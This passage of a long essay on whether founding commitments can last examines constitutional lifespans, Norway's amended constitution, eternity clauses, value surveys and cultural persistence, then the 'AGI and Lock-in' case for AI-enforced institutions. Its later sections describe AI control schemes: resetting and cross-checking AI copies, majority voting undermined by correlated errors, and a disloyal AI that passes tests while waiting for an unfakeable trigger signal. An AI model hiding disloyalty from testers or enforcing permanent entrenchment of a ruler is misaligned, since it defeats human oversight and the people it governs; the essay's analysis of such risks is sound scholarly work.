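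France is a more hopeful case for the survival of founding commitments. Its constitution of 1791 lasted little more than a year, and Elkins and colleagues count fourteen more after it. Yet the present constitution, from 1958, incorporates the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, although emperors, restored kings and the Vichy regime had all governed without it in between. The commitment survived as something people could return to. A table of constitutional lifespans misses this because it shows only fourteen failures and one constitution still in force.

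### What goes with a longer life

To explain why most constitutions end, Elkins and colleagues start with a leader who wants something the constitution forbids, such as another term as president. The leader can obey, change the rule lawfully, or throw the constitution out. The leader is likely to obey only if other people would resist a violation, and anyone who resists alone will probably lose. A written text helps because it defines what counts as a violation, so each person can expect others to object at the same time. If resistance looks likely but lawful change is easy, the leader will tend to amend the constitution and keep the rest of it.

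Latin American presidents facing term limits have replaced the constitution, amended it or obeyed it. Brazil's constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia in the 1990s and 2000s gained extra terms through constitutional amendments. Mexican presidents have obeyed the one-term limit in the constitution of 1917.

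The researchers then tested which features of a constitution go with a longer life, controlling for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic division. They scored each constitution's flexibility from its amendment procedure alone, using their estimate of how far each type of procedure raises the yearly chance of an amendment. They could not count amendments instead, because the turmoil that leads to amendments also leads to replacements. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also lasted longer where a court could review laws and so reinterpret the text.

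Inclusive adoption, through a referendum or an elected convention, was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a vote of approval may mean little. On the third feature, specific text, the researchers had expected short and general constitutions to last because they are easier to adapt, but longer ones were slightly more durable. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that detail shows the parties trusted each other enough to agree on it, and gives powerful groups something to defend. This explanation is plausible, though they offered it after seeing the result. It also counts slightly against leaving founding principles vague so that everyone can accept them.

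These figures are correlations, and people who already trust each other may be more willing to choose an easy amendment procedure. Written rules are also an imperfect guide to flexibility. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* argues that most studies of the subject focus on the written procedure and neglect what happens in practice. The figures therefore don't show that a country could add decades to its constitution's life by lowering the threshold for amendment.

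The finding still matters for lock-in, because the feature most strongly tied to a constitution's survival is the one that lets people amend it. A constitution that has lasted two centuries is good evidence that its amendment procedure has lasted, but much weaker evidence that its other commitments have. For example, the presidents who amended away their term limits kept their constitutions in force by removing a restraint on themselves.

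### Norway since 1814

Norway has the second-oldest national constitution still in force, after that of the United States. An elected assembly wrote it at Eidsvoll in 1814. Ginsburg and Melton report that Norwegians have since made 316 amendments in 67 different years. They have amended it in at least three years of every decade since 1850, except the 1940s.

Norway's constitution at first gave the vote only to property holders and civil servants. Parliament extended the vote to taxpayers in 1884, to nearly all men over 25 in 1898, to tax-paying women in 1907 and to women generally in 1913. The original constitution also barred Jews and Jesuits from the kingdom. Parliament lifted the ban on Jews in 1851 and the ban on Jesuits in 1956. Public officials once had to belong to the Lutheran state church, and parliament removed the last such requirement, which covered half the cabinet, in 2012.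 Other amendments gave the state duties towards the Sami people and the environment, and in 2014 parliament added a bill of rights (Kierulf, 2017, *Developments in Norwegian Constitutional Law*).

The largest change in how Norway is governed came through impeachment rather than an agreed amendment. From the 1870s parliament wanted the king's ministers to answer to it, but the king vetoed the amendment each time parliament passed it. The constitution did not settle whether he could block an amendment permanently, and Ginsburg and Melton think neither side had the better reading of the text. Parliament's leaders won in the 1880s by impeaching the ministers, and King Oscar gave way. The power to choose the government passed from the king to parliament under the same constitution.

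The 1814 constitution also contains an early unamendable clause, which bars amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit". Norwegians have still moved power from king to parliament and loosened the tie between church and state. The monarchy has also remained open to debate. In February 2026, members of parliament voted on whether to make the country a republic and rejected the proposal, according to the Storting's *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution* (2026).

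Judged by the working list of Enlightenment values, Norway moved closer to the founding commitments by rewriting its 1814 constitution. If the original text had been locked in perfectly, it would still bar Jews from the country and most of today's voters from voting. Ginsburg and Melton find that the amended document now resembles constitutions of the 1990s and 2000s more than it resembles the old American, Dutch and Belgian ones. It has therefore survived in good part because Norwegians adopted what other countries were adopting.

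Survival also owes something to luck. States wrote 37 constitutions between 1789 and 1814, and only the American and Norwegian ones survive. In 1940 the German invaders demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a puppet government under Vidkun Quisling. Ginsburg and Melton think that if he had agreed, Norwegians might well have wanted a new constitution after the war. Two survivors are also weak evidence of what makes a constitution last. The United States Constitution does badly on all three of the features that go with long life, since it is short, hard to amend and the work of a small group who exceeded their instructions. Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 although she smoked until she was 117. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, considers the Constitution effectively unamendable since 1971, and judges have done much of the updating that Norwegians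 do by vote.

### Do unamendable clauses work?

Roznai examined 742 constitutions, past and present, and found unamendable provisions in 212 of them, or 28 per cent. The share rose from 17 per cent of constitutions written before 1945 to 27 per cent of those written between 1945 and 1988, and 54 per cent of those written from 1989 to 2013. This is why some sources say that about a quarter of constitutions have such provisions and others say about half. Counts also depend on whether they include wording as vague as Norway's, which protects the "spirit" of its constitution.

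Eternity clauses protect very different things. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017) lists presidential term limits, human rights, the republican or monarchical form of the state, and its territory. Turkey makes secularism unamendable, and Algeria does the same for Islam. Fiji's 2013 constitution protects its immunity provisions in this way. The people in charge at the founding can use these clauses to preserve whatever they most want to keep, including their own safety from prosecution.

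There is no good statistical test of whether unamendable clauses work. Countries often adopt them just after a war or a dictatorship, when any constitution is at risk, so a simple comparison of lifespans would make the clauses look less effective than they are. They also forbid only amendment, so they do not stop a foreign army or someone prepared to discard the constitution. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment for ten years, but the country had a new one by 1831. Tunisia's constitution of 2014 had several unamendable provisions, but President Kais Saied replaced the whole document in 2022. Ukraine's constitution barred any amendment that would violate the country's territorial integrity, but, as Suteu points out, this did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014.

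Germany is the usual example of success. Its parliament has amended the Basic Law more than fifty times since 1949 and left the protected principles in place. But in the first seventy-five years, the Constitutional Court did not strike down a single amendment for violating them. The record doesn't show whether the clause deterred politicians from trying or whether Germans after 1945 would have kept human dignity and democracy without it. Such clauses may do the most good against a government that wants to weaken a commitment while still appearing lawful, because they take away its most respectable means of doing so.

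### The same word for different beliefs

A commitment can also change without anyone amending a text. In *What Is Liberalism?* (2014), the political theorist Duncan Bell traces the word "liberalism" through two centuries of British and American writing. He shows that hardly anyone in the nineteenth century thought John Locke, who died in 1704, had founded the liberal tradition, though most students now learn that he did. Writers of that time usually dated liberalism from the age of the French Revolution or later, and read Locke as a Whig or as a philosopher of knowledge. In Bell's account, Locke came to be seen as a liberal between about 1930 and 1950.

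The reason was largely political. Faced with fascism and then communism, British and American writers needed a name for what their side had in common. They broadened "liberalism" from one contested position among several to the central tradition of the West, and traced it back to earlier thinkers. "Liberal democracy", a phrase few people used before the 1930s, became an ordinary description of their countries. Classical and social liberals had earlier disagreed about what liberty requires, but people now also revised their account of who the founders were.

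Bell proposes to count as liberal all the arguments that people have classified as liberal and that other self-described liberals have recognised as such, across time and place. This works well for historians because it doesn't make one period's liberals the judges of all the others. But it is no use as a test of faithfulness to founding commitments, because any change that enough liberals accepted would count as liberal. If people in a million years call themselves heirs of the Enlightenment, their name and the ancestors they list will be poor evidence that they are, since they may have chosen both recently.

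### What people say they value

Surveys can measure values more directly, though only for the last few decades. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries similar questions since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used answers given by 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 to see whether countries were becoming more alike. For each of 40 values, they calculated each country's average answer and measured how widely the averages were spread at each point in time.

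The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 values, and the median correlation between time and spread was 0.28. In a model of all 40 values together, the standardised effect of time was 0.17, a modest but clear trend. Values related to tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Income per person grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada, and the importance of teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong.

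Countries' values can diverge even when they change in the same direction, if some change faster than others. The review *Cultures and Persons* describes work by the political scientist Christian Welzel on what he calls emancipative values, which include personal freedom and equality between the sexes. Support for these values rose in almost every country he studied, but faster in knowledge-based economies than in traditional ones. Forty years of survey data cannot show whether the slower countries will catch up, stop or reverse. The survey has also added many countries since it began, so researchers have to separate real divergence in values from the effect of a more varied sample.

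These results fit poorly with the idea that old Enlightenment commitments are steadily converging on one worldwide outcome. They also show how fast values can change while the basic rules stay the same, as when Canadians changed their minds about homosexuality within a generation without needing a new constitution.

### Attitudes that last for centuries

Some economists find that local attitudes can last far longer than any constitution. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied German towns that had Jewish communities at the time of the Black Death. In 1348–50, people in many of these towns, but not all, blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them. Nearly six centuries later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were roughly six times as likely in the towns with a medieval massacre, and those towns also gave the Nazi Party more votes. The link was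 weaker in cities with much trade or immigration.

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon compared survey answers from members of different ethnic groups. People whose ancestors had suffered more from the slave trade trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. An increase of one standard deviation in a group's exposure was associated with trust about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. The difference is small for any one person, but striking more than a century after the trade ended.

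In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn asked why some groups hold on to tradition more than others. They reasoned that older generations' customs are a less useful guide when conditions keep changing. Using reconstructions of past climate, they found that groups whose ancestors lived with more variation in climate from one generation to the next now attach less importance to tradition. If their explanation is right, inherited values should weaken in a society that changes its own circumstances quickly.

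The economist Morgan Kelly doubts much of this literature. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he points out that nearby places tend to be alike in many ways, so three hundred towns are not three hundred independent pieces of evidence. To see how much this matters, he generated sets of random numbers that varied smoothly across a map, as temperature does, and tested whether one set could "explain" another. Very often it appeared to, with a statistical confidence overstated by several orders of magnitude. He then re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, random map noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did.

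Kelly's result means that the very high confidence levels in this literature deserve little trust unless the researchers have checked for spatial noise. It does not prove that any particular finding is false, and some designs are less exposed to the problem. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, also compared towns with close neighbours, which removes much of the regional resemblance.

Even the sound results only compare places with one another, so they don't show that values stayed the same. A town can remain more hostile to a minority than the next town for six hundred years while hostility in both rises and falls enormously. Germany changed its religion, its economy and its form of government several times over that period. A difference between towns lasted through all of it, and could have lasted even if nearly everything else about the towns changed.

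### From centuries to longer spans

It is tempting to extend the constitutional record forwards, and the attempt shows how little it can bear. Elkins and colleagues mostly use a Weibull model, a standard formula in which the risk of ending can fall steadily with age. The chance of surviving to age *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*),

where λ sets the timescale and a value of *k* below 1 means that the risk declines. Two points on the survival curve are enough to fix both numbers. Half of constitutions end by age 18. For age fifty the 2007 paper gives a survival rate of 19 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another. With 19 per cent, *k* is about 0.86, and a new constitution has roughly one chance in two billion of lasting a thousand years. With 25 per cent, *k* is about 0.68, and the chance is one in 40,000. A difference that hardly matters at fifty years changes the answer at a thousand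 by a factor of more than 50,000. For a million years, both versions give a chance too small to be worth writing down.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a rule would need an average risk of ending of about seven in ten million each year. Of the 792 constitutions, 600 had ended. If their mean age was 17 years, they had been in force for about 13,500 years in total, so their risk of ending was over 4 per cent a year, more than 60,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. Even if none had ended, 13,500 years in force could only have shown that the yearly risk was probably below about one in 4,500.

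Religions have longer records than constitutions, and several have kept recognisable texts and practices for over two thousand years. These religions show that a commitment can last for millennia under human conditions. They can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because nobody knows how many others began at the same time and disappeared, leaving no record.

The larger difficulty is that the causes of failure may change. Constitutions ended because leaders wanted more power, armies lost wars and new generations had no part in the bargain their grandparents made. Everyone who held a commitment died within a few decades, so they had to teach it to others, who might learn it badly or reject it. Extending the historical rate into the future means assuming that these causes will persist for as long as civilisation lasts.

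## Could technology preserve founding commitments for millions of years?

Ambitious leaders, lost wars and unpersuaded successors ended most past constitutions. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that advanced AI could remove these causes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would become possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They argue only that this is technically feasible, not that anybody will do it, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders could not later change. Values might also settle by default, without great effort, if people stopped ageing, had no major technologies left to invent and could easily give AI systems any goal they liked.

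### Why past regimes fell

Foreigners have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth, to conquer it or set such an example.

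Leaders also die, and their successors may disagree with them. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power before old age matters, while in regimes that outlive their leaders, the ideology changes under a new leader. AI systems would not age, and backup copies would protect them from accidents and assassins.

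New technology changes which values do well. Farming gathered people into large groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. It might stop mattering well before then, because a coalition that already controlled nearly all the world's wealth and weapons could lose a small advantage and still stay in control.

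Rebels have usually needed help from inside the regime, or at least soldiers who didn't stop them. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, nobody inside could give that help. This could protect a free society or endanger it. Elkins and colleagues think leaders obey a constitution when they expect other people to resist a violation. That resistance would be certain if AI forces refused unconstitutional orders, but hopeless if they obeyed the leader.

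### Storing values without decay

Writing preserves little of the judgement people would use to apply their principles to new cases. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates, because they did not write down enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds instead. A stored mind might be a *whole-brain emulation*, which is a working digital copy of a particular human brain, or a new AI that had spent a long time asking the founders how their principles apply to hard cases. Later generations could question it in as much detail as they liked.

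The data would also have to survive. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a co-author calculated how many copies this would take, assuming that each bit of computer memory has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on a given day. An unprotected bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If a computer keeps three copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up a million errors or more in that time. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

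To guard against fires and earthquakes, the scheme also keeps the data at five sites and replaces any site within a day of its loss. Even if each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster every day, the chance that at least one was always working would be 99.96 per cent. In total, the scheme needs 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of data. Storing everything a civilisation records this way would be a heavy burden, but storing the minds of a few judges would be trivial. The calculation assumes that disasters strike the sites independently, which would not hold if an enemy attacked all five, and that somebody keeps replacing worn-out hardware. Under those conditions, the paper's description of this step as solid seems fair.

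### Catching drift

A perfectly stored mind stays unchanged only while it is switched off. To govern, it has to learn about the world, and learning may change what it values. Protecting its values from that change could be hard, because human values seem to be spread through many habits and intuitions, and AI values may be too. If an AI's goals were instead stored in one separate file, its designers could protect that file while the AI kept learning.

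Nobody yet has a reliable way to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its designers intend, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in needs only an easier version of this task. The AI would not have to be more intelligent than humans, or cheap enough to compete with careless rivals, if a dominant institution could ban those rivals. Its values would only need to be close to the founders' values.

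To prevent later drift, the institution could wake a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, tell it only what it needed to know and switch it off afterwards. It could brief several copies with the same evidence in different orders and check whether they agreed. Less-informed copies could question better-informed ones and report any answer the original would never have accepted. AI systems that needed long experience for their work would have supervisors and regular tests.

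Tests might miss a disloyal AI that waits for a signal testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody has managed to factorise. The answer would be to supervise the AI more closely whenever such a signal appeared, and to use tools for reading its internal workings. If the systems could suffer, constantly resetting them might also be a serious wrong, a question the paper raises but sets aside.

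Voting is meant to remove the random mistakes that remain. Suppose five copies of a constitutional judge each get 1 per cent of cases wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three copies are. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99². Four or five errors are much rarer. The total is 0.00000985, or about one case in 100,000.

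Now suppose that in one case out of every thousand all five copies are wrong together, because the AI they came from misunderstood what the founders meant by "equal". Each copy is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but the majority is now wrong about once in 1,000 cases, a hundred times as often as before. Adding more copies does not help, because a thousand of them would all make the same mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the general rule. If each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters, then the share of voters who are right has variance

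*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

With no correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With positive correlation it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ.

Engineers met this problem long ago in ordinary software. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and follow the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions from the same requirements, and each went through a million tests. Many failed on the same inputs. The researchers concluded, in a passage the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes, that for this program the assumption of independence "does not hold".

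Current AI models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or if both are accurate, which suggests that models make more of the same errors as they improve. The copies in a locked-in court would be far more alike than models from competing companies.

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* raised the same objection in its online discussion, using the example of a civilisation devoted to producing pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, so they approve a design that actually produces something else. The authors' side replied that the civilisation could repeat its thinking under many different conditions,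 with many different people and AIs reviewing it. This is the right remedy because it makes the judges less alike, but it also gives up some of the uniformity that made the original values easy to preserve. An institution could instead forbid its AIs to do anything resembling philosophy, but the authors' side called that a bad idea.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about eliminating internal drift than about storage. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they have not identified and ruled out every possible source.

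### Keeping power

The argument also depends on an institution that nobody can overthrow. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes one that already has unchallenged economic and military power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Its AI systems could far outnumber its potential opponents. In 2022, it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, and the price has historically fallen fast, so even assigning a separate AI to watch each person might take only a small share of a rich economy. The paper suggests that the institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone. It might have to control only weapons of mass destruction, rival armies and unauthorised journeys into space, and it could still let people change its laws by voting.

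Natural disasters become a serious threat over millions of years. Ord puts the risk that one causes an existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 per century. If that rate held for a million years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because the dust they throw up would block sunlight and kill plants. AI systems with nuclear power or stored fuel could keep working through several years of darkness, and they could probably learn to deflect asteroids too.

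The authors also call this part of the argument solid, assuming a dominant institution exists. They are most confident about preserving commitments for a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could do that while remaining completely static. They think preservation for a trillion years is more likely than not to succeed if no aliens interfere, and give it at least a 20 per cent chance of being feasible.

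The most confident of these estimates give little reason to expect that a society founded on free inquiry could preserve its commitments. Such a society would have to keep learning and arguing, and the estimates are least certain about whether values would stay the same as a society learns. A society that wanted to preserve only its rituals would have an easier task.

### From ten years to a million

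MacAskill's Forethought essay accepts this argument and adds other ways early choices could last. One is immortality, which he illustrates by imagining that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He says people might also design their successors' values or permanently alter their own.

As MacAskill describes it, technological maturity would end disruptive inventions and give rulers excellent forecasts, so fewer would lose power by mistake. If very few people held power, they would face less competition that could force a change of course. A dictator could still decide to give up power or think hard about morality, but nobody could make the dictator listen to an objection.

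Lock-in could happen without a single ruler if defence were much easier than attack, because many separate powers could each hold what they had. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so hard to conquer that the advantage would last. Whoever received them in the first division of space could then keep them indefinitely, and that division might come early. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

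Lock-in can begin before any of this technology is complete. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, and it means a civilisation could become irreversibly locked in before anyone knows how to build a permanent institution.

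Seventeen periods, starting with ten years and each twice as long as the last, add up to 1.3 million years. If the leaders had a 90 per cent chance of getting through each period, they would have about a 17 per cent chance of getting through all seventeen. With a 99 per cent chance for each, they would have an 84 per cent chance overall. These odds require the annual risk to roughly halve from one period to the next, but the risk to past constitutions fell far more slowly with age. The weak point is the assumption that getting through each period will let the leaders secure one twice as long. Many rulers have secured ten years of power, and hardly any of their regimes then became steadily safer for centuries.

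Entrenchment can expand in scope as well as duration. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes leaders who at first only secure their own power and later start to lock in laws and values, perhaps without a long-term plan. The same gradual process could help people who want to keep reflecting, if a month's pause for reflection persuaded them to take a longer one.

MacAskill's example of a good outcome is the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted for 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligent AI, and the world order afterwards includes AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. However, the founders had no control over either condition. The AI systems would also enforce the values as Americans understood them when they built the systems, including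 abolition and votes for women. The founders would have influenced the outcome early on, but later generations would have chosen much of what became permanent.

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that extensive control over the future will become possible this century and that somebody will try to use it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the worst version of such control, argues that a totalitarian regime is not particularly likely to lock itself in, because it would face serious technical obstacles and human resistance.

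### Would the values really stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of this rests on a confusion between lasting and staying the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots". The best reply is that these things change largely because people change them. New members join clubs, and programmers edit software to suit new machines. Firms have also had no way to bring back their founders, unchanged, and ask whether a new strategy is acceptable.

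Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes Hanson as making a stronger version of the point: many parts of a large, complex system affect what it does, so it is hard to isolate a small part that holds the values. Tomasik adds that AI goals are easier to edit than human ones, so AI might make values drift faster unless there is a deliberate effort to preserve them. Self-improvement is a further risk, because an AI that rewrote itself a billion times would have even odds of avoiding harmful mistakes only if the chance of one in each rewrite were below about seven in ten billion.

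*AGI and Lock-in* replies that an institution doesn't need to isolate the values if it can keep restoring the whole mind, and that it can stop improving its AI once the AI is good enough. Both remedies probably work better for an institution without rivals, since a rival that kept improving its AI would overtake it.

Hanson doubts anybody will be in that position. He thinks MacAskill's book offers only one scenario for a single power taking over the world, a sudden leap in one AI's abilities, which he finds implausible. But lock-in could also happen without a takeover. The major powers could create a common institution, sign a treaty enforced by AI systems on both sides, or each become stable behind strong defences. These routes answer the claim that lock-in needs a sudden leap, but they do not make lock-in likely. The *AGI and Lock-in* side concedes in the discussion that competition between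 several powers could prevent it in practice.

Competition also discourages resetting minds. Hanson's *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021) imagines an economy in which emulated people do nearly all the work. Replacing them with copies from generations ago would be "crazy expensive", because the old copies would know only how to work in the old world. Societies that avoided this expense would outcompete those that did not. A reply below the essay suggests that a ruler could reduce the expense by resetting the minds but keeping the results of their research. Hanson accepts that harmless things like the colour of virtual wallpaper could be kept unchanged at little expense, and says he does worry about a world government or a place that is very easy to defend.

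This suggests that under competition, the commitments most likely to last are those that least weaken a society's ability to compete. Free public reasoning may make up for any disadvantage it creates if it helps a society find its mistakes. Equal legal standing for people whose work is no longer needed might make a society less competitive.

Hanson's remaining objection is that a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would still meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That rules out "forever", but a billion years is a thousand times longer than the million years in question here. Even such a meeting might not end the lock-in if settled territory turned out to be easy to defend.

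Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, finds lock-in plausible but is "far from confident" in the reasoning. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he sorts the causes of past change by how easily technology could remove them. Ageing, new generations, poor control and natural events seem removable to him, but attack by other societies does not, because governments of digital people could still fight one another. He thinks such attacks might stop if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if rivals agreed to divide the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack.

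Karnofsky also thinks endless competition might be predictable, since it would favour whoever worked hardest and fought best. In that case, founding commitments would survive only where they helped a society compete.

On the other side, he argues that a society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it, whereas a society that wants it may need only a few years to make it permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that if a civilisation had a one in 10,000 chance each year of falling into a state it could not leave, it would more likely than not have done so within 7,000 years. This argument works only if leaving such a state is far less likely than entering it, which Hanson disputes. Still, anyone who expects free argument to continue for a million years has to explain why nobody will permanently end it in that time.

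### The ghosts of Madison and Hamilton

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent, assuming the technology works. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, put the army and police under AI systems that obey it, and keep copies of the AI in many places. Whenever the enforcing systems had learnt enough to raise doubts about their loyalty, the power would reload the original AI and compare them with it. MacAskill compares this to Americans being able to ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

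In Dworkin's terms, the founders laid down general concepts such as liberty, but they also had conceptions of what each one required. A system that stored their minds might preserve both. James Madison held more than a hundred people in slavery and did not free them in his will. If his stored judgement had decided what liberty required, it would have allowed slavery. When Chief Justice Taney decided *Dred Scott* in 1857, he asked what the framers would have meant, and with a perfect copy of them he could have asked them directly.

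An emulation of Madison that read two centuries of history could conclude that slavery had always violated his own principles, as Dworkin's parent does when a child points out an unfairness. But *AGI and Lock-in* proposes to detect drift by having a less-informed copy check the conclusions of a better-informed one. A copy with only Madison's knowledge from 1787 might well decide that the emulation had been corrupted if it now wanted Congress to free every slave in the country. The paper acknowledges that its methods can suppress change that comes from reflection as well as change that nobody wants. Telling the two apart would require a view about which arguments ought to persuade Madison.

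The founders' preserved minds would also disagree with each other. In 1791 Hamilton argued that Congress could set up a national bank, and Madison argued that it could not. By 1816 Madison was president and signed a bill for a second bank, having decided that long public acceptance had settled the question. Three years later, in a letter that AM Digital reproduces, he complained that the Supreme Court's broad reading of federal power seemed to "break down the landmarks" in the Constitution. Because his views changed over time, anyone preserving his judgement would have to choose which year's version to keep.

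Madison did not think people should consult him about what the Constitution means. In a letter of September 1821, which Horn (2015) reproduces, he wrote that the debates of the Constitutional Convention "can have no authoritative character" on its meaning. He thought the meaning had to come from the text or, failing that, from the sense the people gave it in their state conventions. In a letter that December, available on ConSource, he wrote that everyone had a duty to support the Constitution as the nation understood it at ratification, whatever opinions had gone into forming it. Madison's position takes authority away from the founders, but it does not solve the problem of slavery, because the nation of 1788 had accepted slavery too.

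A founding generation could store three quite different things.

| What it stores | Who decides a new case | What stays fixed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text | Later readers | The words | Readers change the meaning and keep the words |
| A founder's judgement | The stored mind | The founder's own conceptions | Old errors become permanent |
| A procedure for revision | Whoever the procedure names | Who may change the rules, and how | People use the procedure to abolish the other commitments |

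An AI could be told to apply only the concept of equality, working out what it requires regardless of what the founders thought. This would avoid preserving the founders' prejudices, but the result would depend on the AI's own moral judgement, which they could not check in advance for cases they had never imagined. If they tried to check it by going through hard cases with the AI, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, they would again be teaching it their own conceptions of equality.

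A procedure looks safer, because people living at the time decide what to change. An AI built in 1787 to enforce the Constitution, including its amendment rules, could have allowed Americans to abolish slavery. But in 1865 it would have faced a difficult decision about whether to count the votes of former Confederate states. The Thirteenth Amendment needed the approval of 27 of the 36 states, and eight of the 27 that had approved it by that December were former Confederate states. Several of them had new governments that were under pressure from the president to ratify. An AI that applied the rules strictly might have refused to count those eight states.

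## How much can vary when some commitments stay fixed?

An AI built to enforce only a rule of amendment would let later generations decide nearly everything else. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much could still vary. Suppose we describe a society by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses money, whether parents raise their own children and whether anyone may criticise the government in public. If any combination of answers is possible, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible societies. If five of the features are founding commitments that never change, the other fifteen can still combine in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways.

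Fixing five features therefore removes 31 of every 32 possible combinations, but a civilisation that tried a new one of the remaining combinations every thirty years would still need almost a million years to try them all.

Real features are not independent, and the number of possible societies falls quickly when fixing one feature also fixes others. If each of the five commitments also fixes two other features, only five features stay open. That leaves 32 possible societies, and the same civilisation could go through all of them in 960 years. If each commitment fixes three other features, none stay open and only one society is possible.

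Commitments can also make some features of a society more likely without requiring them. Suppose they make one answer to each of the other fifteen questions 90 per cent likely. All 32,768 societies are still possible, but there is a 21 per cent chance of getting the single most likely one. Entropy, the usual measure of spread in information theory, is about 0.47 bits for each question, compared with one bit if both answers were equally likely. The total for all fifteen is about seven bits, the same as for roughly 130 equally likely societies. Lock-in depends on which outcomes remain likely, not on which are possible, so a society could lock in far more than it meant to.

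People disagree about how much the Enlightenment commitments settle. Equal rights exclude slavery and hereditary castes, and free public reasoning excludes laws against blasphemy. It is harder to say what the commitments require of the economy. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that political freedom has never lasted without a largely private market economy. If he was right, government by consent settles a good deal about property. Portugal's constituent assembly disagreed, and in 1976 it adopted a constitution meant to combine democracy with collective ownership.

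The number of possible combinations also doesn't show whether the differences between societies matter. Adding ten yes-or-no questions about festivals multiplies that number by 1,024, but two societies that differ on all ten may be more alike than two that differ only on whether people can buy and sell one another's children. Judging how much better one society is than another requires a view about what is good, which a list of features does not provide.

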